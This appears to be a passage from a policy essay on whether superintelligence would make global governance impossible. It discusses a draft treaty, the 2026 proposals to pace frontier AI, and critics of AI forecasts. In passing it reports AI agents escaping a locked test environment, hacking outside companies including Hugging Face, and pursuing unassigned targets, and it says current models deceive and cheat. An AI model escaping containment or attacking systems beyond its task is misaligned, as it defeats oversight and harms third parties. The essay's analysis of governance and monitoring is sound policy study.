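Growing stocks of chips could undermine a halt even if algorithms stopped improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a rival six months behind. If the rival secretly resumed research at the start, it would need twelve months to catch up, which would give the leader time to notice and respond. But computing power doubles every six months during the pause, so after two years the rival would need less than six months. As that time shrinks, each side has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other from cheating. In the example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth from month 19.

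Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 32, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. Gan presents these figures as illustrations, and the costs don't include the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets. The draft treaty offers a partial remedy by letting its Council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year.

### Secret projects, outsiders and the use of force

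The most obvious objection is that a government could sign the treaty and cheat. Scher and colleagues reply that a large project needs many chips and many people, any of whom might expose it. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum abroad. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's request, up to twenty times a year in each country. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers developing a completely different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to catch.

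Another weakness is that the Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. The treaty makes up for this only by letting both countries use their own spies and satellites and act on what they find. As with the Baruch Plan, a veto would not stop a state from responding to a violation on its own.

Countries that refuse to join are another problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but other countries didn't, the pause might last a couple of years. The treaty therefore forbids members to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members, which gives other countries a reason to join. This incentive is strong as long as advanced AI needs thousands of chips from a few factories,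 but it would stop working if advanced AI needed far fewer chips.

If sanctions failed, members could attack an outsider's data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to do this, and that spelling out the threat makes it more effective. The threat would be least credible against a nuclear power. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They add that either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

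Powerful members could also use the treaty as a pretext for attacking countries they disliked. To prevent this, the text requires the attacker to publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and it forbids annexation and regime change. The Council would review each attack afterwards. But it works by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, while smaller countries would have no such protection.

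The treaty has governments track researchers and search for chips, and they might turn these powers on their own citizens. Scher and colleagues answer that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence, which would be a far greater threat to freedom. They also suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but a government could still use the search for chips as an excuse to watch its critics.

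### Whether rivals have reason to agree

A treaty led by the United States and China needs both governments to prefer it to a race. Rendall and colleagues argue that each has a vital interest in avoiding a race, because it could end in defeat, in war or in the loss of human control over AI. Even a mistaken fear could lead to war. If one side thought AI might soon let the other find its missile submarines or shoot down its missiles, it might be quick to attack in a crisis. The two governments' clearest common interest is in preventing the loss of human control.

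Whether a government should accept a treaty depends heavily on how likely it thinks it is to win the race. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a reliable agreement 0.5, and racing carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction. A government that believes it has an even chance of winning if everyone survives can expect at most 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from racing, so it should prefer the agreement even if it considers extinction no worse than defeat. A government that is 80 per cent sure of winning if everyone survives can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, minus a tenth of the harm it assigns to extinction. It should agree only if that harm is above 2.2, more than twice the value of victory.

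The leading country is therefore harder to persuade, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might reason like those who said "Better dead than Red" during the Cold War, meaning that defeat was worse than nuclear war. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they would hardly consider the risk of extinction.

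Neither China's behaviour nor that of the United States shows that a race to superintelligence is unavoidable. Rendall and colleagues find that China, at least in public, doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but his government has allowed Nvidia to sell some highly capable chips to China, which seems inconsistent with racing against it. Still, if American leaders keep describing AI development as a race, they could persuade China to join one.

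Even so, Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions would last, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware "in the long run". How long that takes depends partly on whether limits on research are effective. Even a treaty that failed after fifteen years would have given researchers that time to make AI safer.

They have more hope for joint research on safety, which might succeed even if every other initiative failed. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This kind of cooperation needs no inspectors or agreement on limits, but it would leave both countries free to keep racing. It would help only if researchers found a solution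 before either country built a superintelligence, and if the country that got there first took the time to use the solution.

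## The attempts of 2026 to slow frontier AI

The steps that companies and governments discussed in 2026 were much smaller than those in the draft treaty. Most concerned frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at any given time, and most were American. They are still a useful test of existing institutions, because the heads of the leading AI companies were publicly asking for limits on their own work.

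### The July letter

On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly twenty years. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the news pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. By early May, the Commerce Department had agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes as a sharp change from prioritizing rapid innovation.

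An executive order of 2 June went a little further. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* explains that it invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. Officials had until 1 August to work out how the tests would run, and Semafor reports that they finished on time. But companies could decline to take part, and the White House had no plans to publish the details, according to Forlini (2026). Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the testing process was any good.

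On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

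The signatories of the one-sentence letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* describes these as tools for a verifiable brake. The signatories wanted the brake available "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but did not ask anyone to use it yet.

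AI companies face the same coordination problem as Land's Italian cities. Being able to verify that rivals were slowing down would ease it, because each company would then have less reason to keep racing. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz adds that without groundwork laid in advance, companies and governments will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

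### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had pursued targets nobody had told them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

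Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers would not have known how to use the time. He wrote that studying the dangers of AI on the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and act on their own, so researchers can learn from them. He believed that an extra year or two spent making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk.

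He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

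Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella was also a supporter and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for later legislation, but it is voluntary and "morally binding", not legally binding.

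On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for a law. He still considered a complete halt both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His outline, which Parekh summarises, would apply only to companies at or near the frontier and has five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
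- The government or licensed outsiders would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

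States could pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm it caused carelessly. Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but finds Anthropic's general standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. They wanted shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and a requirement that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. They warned, as quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

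Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety work during that time. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and used some of the time to fix over 18,000 security issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) cites investors and competition as the reasons the wait is 14 days rather than the recommended 60 to 90. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is harsher. Häggström had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 50, and after reading the second essay he changed the 50 to 85.

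### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, accused Amodei of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to suit themselves. He argued that audits and assessments cost about the same whatever a company's size, so Anthropic can afford them but a small firm with many specialised models can't.

Sacks had made a more specific version of this argument in October, about a safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. Sacks predicted that this threshold would eventually cover much smaller companies. He is probably right if the threshold stays fixed, since computing power gets cheaper every year. Lawmakers could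 address this by raising the threshold or exempting companies below a certain size.

Amodei's November outline partly answers the charge by covering only companies near the frontier. VandeHei and Allen answer instead that small models are dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify. These answers conflict, because exempting small developers would mostly resolve Sacks's complaint about costs but leave the dangerous small models unregulated.

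Other critics share the suspicion but want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to slow everyone down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants rules that Anthropic and OpenAI don't write. A leading company may well gain from rules that keep its competitors from catching up. That is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves, but not to go without rules, and Amodei's proposal would let the government block Anthropic's models along with everyone else's.

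### What international bodies can do

An American law would bind only one of the major powers. The UN General Assembly created two bodies with a wider membership in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of forty experts who report once a year on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits, without telling governments what to do. The United States voted against appointing its members. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange views, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can bind a state or inspect a data centre, and both cover only non-military AI.

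The AI summits cannot enforce the commitments made at them. Governments met at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. The United States and China both signed the Bletchley declaration, which acknowledged that AI could do catastrophic harm. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, but the promises were voluntary and no inspectors check whether the companies keep them. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign even a non-binding declaration.

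Talks between the United States and China involve fewer countries but matter more for superintelligence. At a summit in Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to a new round of talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By September they were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Later that month, during President Xi's state visit, they announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November.

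*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, but only because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has renamed the whole technology. The Chinese one says AI. On the announced terms, the dialogue is for exchanging views and the channel is for reporting incidents. Neither limits what the two countries may build or provides for inspections. The channel resembles the nuclear accident convention of 1986, but it imposes no legal duty to report. It also resembles the secure lines of communication in the second of the six stages that Scher and colleagues sketched.

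The most ambitious idea came from the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis endorsed it. So far the pact is only a proposal. Even a principle that everyone can accept would need limits and inspectors to restrain anyone.

### What a wait of 60 to 90 days makes room for

Even the nuclear accident convention took six months, twice as long as the longest wait Amodei proposes. No government could negotiate and ratify a treaty on superintelligence during such a wait, and few legislatures could pass a law.

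Officials could do other things in that time. METR's eleven-week study at Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait, but not a 60-day or 14-day one. The government's voluntary tests need 30 days. Two or three months would also be enough to warn China through the new channel, patch security flaws, or have a court hear a company's objection to a blocking order. A wait therefore helps governments apply existing rules much more than it helps them write new ones.

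Waits also add up, because each generation of models starts a new one. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations once recursive self-improvement takes off. Suppose a new model normally needs 90 days to help produce its successor, or 30 days if research has become much faster.

| Wait | A 90-day generation takes | A 30-day generation takes | Delay over six generations |
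|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 104 days | 44 days | 84 days |
| 60 days | 150 days | 90 days | 360 days |
| 90 days | 180 days | 120 days | 540 days |

A fixed wait slows fast research proportionally more than slow research. A 90-day wait doubles the length of a 90-day generation and quadruples that of a 30-day generation. Over six generations, waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Anthropic's 14 days would add less than three months.

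These are upper limits, because a company could keep using its previous model for research while it waited. It could also make many small improvements instead of a large one and say that no single model was "significantly more capable". The wait starts only once the new model exists, so someone could still steal the model, or it could escape.

A delay of 12 to 18 months is also longer than the American lead. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If only American companies waited, they might lose that lead before the sixth generation. Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to China partly for this reason, but an agreement that Chinese companies would wait too would address the problem more directly.

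### Lack of time, lack of will and lack of means

By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the United States had passed no new law to slow frontier AI, and no international body had adopted a binding limit. Whether this supports the claim that superintelligence would make global governance impossible depends on why neither happened.

Lack of time would be the reason for failure if governments had wanted a limit and had the tools to enforce it, but AI improved before they could finish. Amodei expects something like this, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares politics to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. But American officials moved quickly in 2026 when they chose to. They prepared the testing framework in 60 days, and the White House produced its accord 17 days after Amodei's essay.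 The agreement with China on an incident channel came about four months after the Beijing summit. All three were easy to finish because they required so little, which means they don't show that officials could produce a binding rule as quickly. But eleven weeks that included a national election are also far too short to show that Congress can't act.

Lack of will explains the American outcome better. The White House could have asked Congress to make the tests compulsory, but it preferred a voluntary scheme. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had already suggested in September that an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off the new push for regulation, was "orchestrated". Members of the new Congress want to regulate AI, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*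 that any bill must survive a presidential veto. Another year would not by itself change the same officials' minds.

Lack of will makes a rule unlikely but not impossible, because people change their minds. The administration turned towards testing within a month of learning what Claude Mythos could do. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Few of the poll's respondents had Amodei's waiting period in mind, but a president who wanted strict rules would have public support.

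The signatories of the July letter worried mainly that governments lacked the tools to manage a slowdown. Without tamper-proof monitoring devices, a government that wanted a worldwide slowdown tomorrow would struggle to let useful work continue while proving that nobody was training a new model. This would support the strong claim, that superintelligence would make global governance physically impossible, only if nobody could ever build adequate tools. Most of the tools are unfinished because few people have worked on them, and more money and engineers could change that.

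The strongest case for the impossibility claim from 2026 is that governments unwilling to act now may have too little time left once they become willing. If tamper-resistant monitoring takes two to five years to develop, a government that starts in January 2027 might have it between 2029 and 2032. If it waits for a new president in January 2029, it might have it between 2031 and 2034. If take-off takes ten years, either start could be early enough. If take-off begins now and takes three years, only the earlier start has any chance of being early enough.

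## The objection that an uncertain threat is treated as an absolute limit

Critics of the impossibility claim object that its defenders treat an uncertain outcome as certain. Whether governments run out of time depends on things nobody knows yet, such as how long a take-off would last and when leaders willing to act will hold office. Most people could accept that superintelligence may come, and that if it does, attempts to govern humanity by common rules may fail. Because both premises are uncertain, they show only that those attempts may fail, not that they must.

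Even if global governance were certain to fail, that would not make it impossible. A party that refuses to campaign will lose the election, though it could have won. Likewise, a confident forecast that the United States and China won't sign a treaty doesn't show that they are unable to sign one.

A defender can reply that the claim was only that superintelligence would make global governance impossible if somebody built it, so doubts about whether it will arrive don't affect the claim. This is correct, but it makes the claim much less sweeping. If the conditional is true, governments have an excellent reason to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and they would be acting before it existed. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted is an attempt to do this. To rule that out as well, a defender needs the premise about prevention, which is the one people most often assert with certainty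 but without evidence.

### Where "may" turns into "must"

Some versions of the claim avoid the mistake. The table shows where each version treats a possibility as a certainty, if it does, and what remains of the claim without that step.

| Version | Where a possibility becomes a certainty | What is left without that step |
|---|---|---|
| Land on rival powers | Nowhere | Rivals find restraint hard while they compete |
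| Land on providence | Prevention: no human action can change the outcome | A forecast without a date |
| Berger on complexity | Prevention: an unlikely restriction becomes an impossible one | Limits on technology are improbable |
| Singleton | Overpowering: a plausible outcome becomes the only one | One project might come to rule the world |
| Tivy on internal conflict | Stability: an order with no guarantee becomes one that cannot last | No order lasts forever |
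| Rost on understanding | Oversight: minds that people may not follow become minds they can never check | Rule by such a machine may be illegitimate |
| Barnett on the closing window | Nowhere | Governments can act now but may lose the ability |

Bostrom and Rost don't treat an uncertain threat as an absolute limit, since both leave the outcome open. Anyone who cited them as proof that people cannot govern themselves would be making that mistake. Lê also avoids it, because he doesn't argue from probabilities, but his thesis has no bearing on whether a particular treaty would hold.

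Barnett's version is the hardest to dismiss, because a threat that may never materialize can still make global governance impossible if it does. For example, governance might become impossible after the release of a dangerous model, but people's earlier choices would have determined whether that release happened.

### A worked example

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that take-off will be fast. Suppose also that governance fails 90 per cent of the time if take-off is fast and 40 per cent of the time if it is slow. These figures are invented, but they show how the parts fit together. The total chance of failure is

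0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.27 + 0.28 = 0.55

A 55 per cent chance of failure is grave, but it leaves a 45 per cent chance of success. Governance would be certain to fail only if both failure rates were 100 per cent, and the historical record of treaties cannot support that figure. Someone who thinks the subject is too uncertain for numbers has even less reason to choose 100 per cent.

The calculation also shows which quantities policy could change.

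| Change | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Halve the chance of a fast take-off, from 30% to 15% | 47.5% |
| Cut failure in a fast take-off from 90% to 70% | 49% |
| Cut failure in a slow take-off from 40% to 20% | 41% |
| All three | 27.5% |

Limits on computing power might make a fast take-off less likely. Governments could improve their chances in a fast take-off by agreeing on emergency rules beforehand, and in a slow one by setting up inspectorates and training inspectors. In this example, preparing for a slow take-off helps more because a slow take-off is more likely.

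The evidence of late 2026 suggests that 30 per cent may be too low. If the chance of a fast take-off is 70 per cent, the total chance of failure is 75 per cent, and the priorities change. Cutting the chance of failure in a fast take-off by 20 points now lowers the total by 14 points, while the same cut for a slow take-off lowers it by only six. Forecasts of take-off speed are therefore useful even when they are discouraging, because they help governments decide what to prepare for, which a verdict of "impossible" does not.

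### Risks that accumulate

The best reply to this arithmetic is that governments face the danger every year, for as long as a treaty has to hold. Suppose each year brings a 2 per cent chance of irreversible failure, perhaps because a secret project loses control of its AI. The chance of surviving *n* years is 0.98ⁿ, which is 82 per cent after ten years, 36 per cent after fifty and about 13 per cent after a century. A smaller constant risk only takes longer. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. Eventual failure becomes practically certain, even though the argument assumes only that failure is possible in any given year.

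But this holds only if the yearly risk stays the same. Suppose it is 2 per cent in the first decade and halves every decade. The chance of surviving indefinitely is then

0.98¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰ × 0.995¹⁰ × … ≈ 0.67

Most of the danger comes in the first twenty years. The chance of surviving them is 74 per cent, and all the later centuries together lower the overall chance of survival by only about seven percentage points.

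The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. Reducing the risk to a low level and leaving it there isn't enough, as the table shows.

| Yearly risk | Survival after 100 years | After 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2% | 13% | 2 in a billion | 0 |
| 2% for ten years, then always 0.1% | 75% | 30% | 0 |
| 2% in the first decade, 2%/2 in the second, 2%/3 in the third, and so on | 55% | 35% | 0 |
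| 2%, halving every thirty years | 34% | 30% | 30% |
| 2%, halving every ten years | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The dispute is therefore about whether institutions can make the risk fall, and how fast. They have sometimes managed something similar, as when they tightened the Montreal Protocol and nuclear inspections. But the risk would rise under a treaty that set a fixed limit on computing power and was never updated. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the general difficulty as supplying enough safety while technology gives people ever more power to do damage.

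We can't tell from the absence of nuclear war since 1945 whether the world reduced the risk or was moderately lucky. If the risk had been 2 per cent every year, the chance of eighty years without a nuclear war would have been about 20 per cent.

The chance of success can also accumulate. Suppose that each year brings a 2 per cent chance of failure and a 5 per cent chance that researchers or diplomats remove the danger for good. Success then comes before failure about 71 per cent of the time. If failures are reversible, a rule that has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year, and a 20 per cent chance of revival in each year after a collapse, is in force about 91 per cent of the time in the long run. The accumulated-risk argument against superintelligence is strong mainly because some failures might be permanent.

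### O'Sullivan on manufactured inevitability

Other critics ask who benefits when people believe that superintelligence is coming. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that AI companies have made superintelligence seem inevitable. He points out that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks such a date is near enough to justify enormous investment and far enough away to postpone accountability.

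O'Sullivan argues that the prediction then helps make itself true. Investors put money into companies that seem close to AGI, while other kinds of AI research lose funding. Researchers join these companies, and governments hold back from regulating firms they see as national champions. Talk of a race with China makes restraint look unpatriotic. O'Sullivan interprets executives' claim that nobody can stop progress as "you can't stop us".

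This is a good argument against anyone who treats superintelligence as inevitable. If its arrival depends on funding, hiring and regulation, people could decide these things differently. O'Sullivan would rather politicians spent their time on surveillance, warehouse workers and biased algorithms, but he also suggests international agreements to limit the most dangerous AI research. The impossibility claim rules out exactly this kind of agreement.

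He is less convincing when he describes the forecast as a strategy for power and "less a warning about machines". It could be both, just as insurance companies profit from people's fear of fire even though fire is a real danger. A speaker's interests do affect how much people should trust a warning. If a chief executive would warn of superintelligence whether or not it was close, the warning is no evidence either way, and people have to look at measurements instead. Some measurements were available by late 2026, including METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

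O'Sullivan also argued that the companies could serve as humanity's reluctant guardians only if regulation was minimal. Within a year, Amodei was asking for binding regulation. Someone could answer, as Sacks did, that strict rules benefit a leading company. But if opposing regulation and requesting it both count as evidence of the same strategy, the theory no longer predicts what companies will do.

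*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) considers the related complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. It reconstructs the complaint as the claim that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, moves public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. It finds no evidence for the first effect. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth, and probably for much of the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

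Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with over 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digitalisation programme of Zurich's universities. People who had read dramatic warnings remained highly concerned about current problems. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically take attention away from present ones.

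These results weaken the complaint about public opinion, but they don't measure how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their money, which is most of what worries O'Sullivan. Even if he is right about both, that would be a reason for governments to change what they focus on, not to think superintelligence less likely.

### AI and the apocalypse

Other critics note that predictions about AI closely resemble religious prophecy. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same six stages in both: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the trials, and researchers rescue humanity by aligning the machine with human values. Thelot also mentions a list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, and concludes that warnings about AI matter less for policy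 than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

The policy conclusion doesn't follow. One of Thelot's examples of a rescue is scientists discovering at the last second how to divert an asteroid. That story is structured like a prophecy, but if astronomers saw an asteroid approaching, nobody would consider that resemblance when deciding whether to act. The history of the ozone layer also includes a warning, a threat and a rescue, and the chemistry behind the warning was correct.

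The list of failed predictions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction to it. The record still gives people reason to distrust particular methods. If the dates a preacher derives from scripture keep passing uneventfully, people should ignore the next one. Likewise, they should judge AI forecasts by how well similar forecasts have done.

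In *Whose Singularity?*, Davis (2021) compares forecasters of human-level AI to Harold Camping, an American evangelist who predicted that the world would end on 21 May 2011. When it didn't, Camping recalculated and announced a date in October. Davis says the forecasters first expected human-level AI in the 1960s, then repeatedly moved the date back by about two decades. The criticism of those forecasts is fair. But Davis also relied on the limits of the AI of 2021, which he said could not work without human operation or intervention. AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own, so that part of his case is out of date.

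Davis is more convincing when he argues that optimists and pessimists often share a belief in technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by itself, beyond human control. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) similarly argues that stories of salvation and doom together make AGI seem urgent and unavoidable whether or not it is feasible. A forecast can resemble these stories and still be credible, but not if no evidence could refute it, which is the problem with Land's appeal to providence. Even an apocalyptic forecast avoids this problem if METR could refute it next year.

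### Thiel's fear of world government

Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, takes the apocalypse literally and lectures on it. He fears that alarm about AI could make a world government possible, which is almost the opposite of the claim that superintelligence would make global governance impossible.

In *Part II*, a 2024 Hoover Institution interview, Thiel begins with two novels from the early 1900s, one by Vladimir Solovyov and one by Robert Hugh Benson. In both, the Antichrist, who opposes Christ in Christian prophecy, comes to rule the world. He thinks both have a plot hole because neither novelist could explain why people would submit. As Thiel tells it, the Antichrist simply gives hypnotic speeches. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied a better explanation. A modern Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and offer "peace and safety",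 a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. People who feared for the whole world would give up far more for safety than people in 1750 would have.

Thiel applies this objection to Bostrom's argument that dangerous technologies call for effective global governance. To stop anyone from programming a forbidden AI, he says, a world government would have to monitor every keystroke everywhere. He compares it to an East Germany that no one could leave. He would rather ask "Antichrist or Armageddon?" than "one world or none", because both of his options sound bad and people would look for a third.

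This fear marks a change from his earlier writing. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (Cesarale and Pasquinelli, 2026) quotes an essay Thiel presented in 2004. Drawing on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, Thiel wrote that a world state uniting all of humanity was "a logical impossibility" unless aliens invaded. Schmitt thought that politics depends on having an enemy, and humanity as a whole has none. But a hostile superintelligence could become that enemy, so even on Schmitt's view, it might remove an obstacle to political unity.

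If Thiel's present fear is justified, the impossibility claim is hard to defend. A government able to monitor every keystroke could enforce a limit on training AI. Thiel concedes that such a state might fail anyway and that the AI might "still" go mad, but he treats world government as a real possibility and wants people to prevent it.

Peter Thiel's evidence is mixed. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, according to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), he pointed to tax treaties, sanctions and the financial surveillance that followed the Patriot Act. These show that frightened governments acquire powers and keep them. The draft treaty to prevent superintelligence carries a similar danger. But eighty years of alarm about the atomic bomb have not produced a world state, and the alarm of 2026 has not yet produced any binding international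 limit on AI.

Thiel makes a mistake similar to the one he criticises. Regulation might lead to a global tyranny, and it would be reasonable to design treaties with that risk in mind. But Reason reports that in San Francisco he called Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist", which treats a possible result of their proposals as their purpose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that on this view nobody can discuss any AI regulation in good faith, and adds that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate his businesses. Thiel's financial interest is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but it does not refute the argument, just as OpenAI's profits do not refute warnings about superintelligence.

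Thiel also argues that avoiding technology is dangerous. In the version in *EA as Antichrist*, a world without growth will fight over limited resources, and AI seems to be the only likely source of growth in the near future, so people should accept more risk from it. Even if this is true, it is only an argument against stopping AI altogether. A treaty that left specialised AI alone, as Scher and colleagues' draft does, would still allow a good deal of growth.

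Thiel told the Hoover Institution that trade treaties are worth negotiating if the negotiators don't believe in free trade and will hold out over the details. A treaty on AI could benefit from the same kind of negotiator. But Thiel has been moving away from such a compromise. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Thiel accused Barack Obama and the pope of using AI's unpopularity to boost their popularity, in closed lectures in Nashville in September and October.

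Although Thiel talks about prophecy, he is less fatalistic than many secular writers on AI. In the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now*, the first part of the same conversation, he says the Bible may describe the end of the world as likely if people are left to themselves, but not as inevitable. He closed the San Francisco lectures by telling his audience that they had choices to make.

### Whether pessimism could fulfil itself

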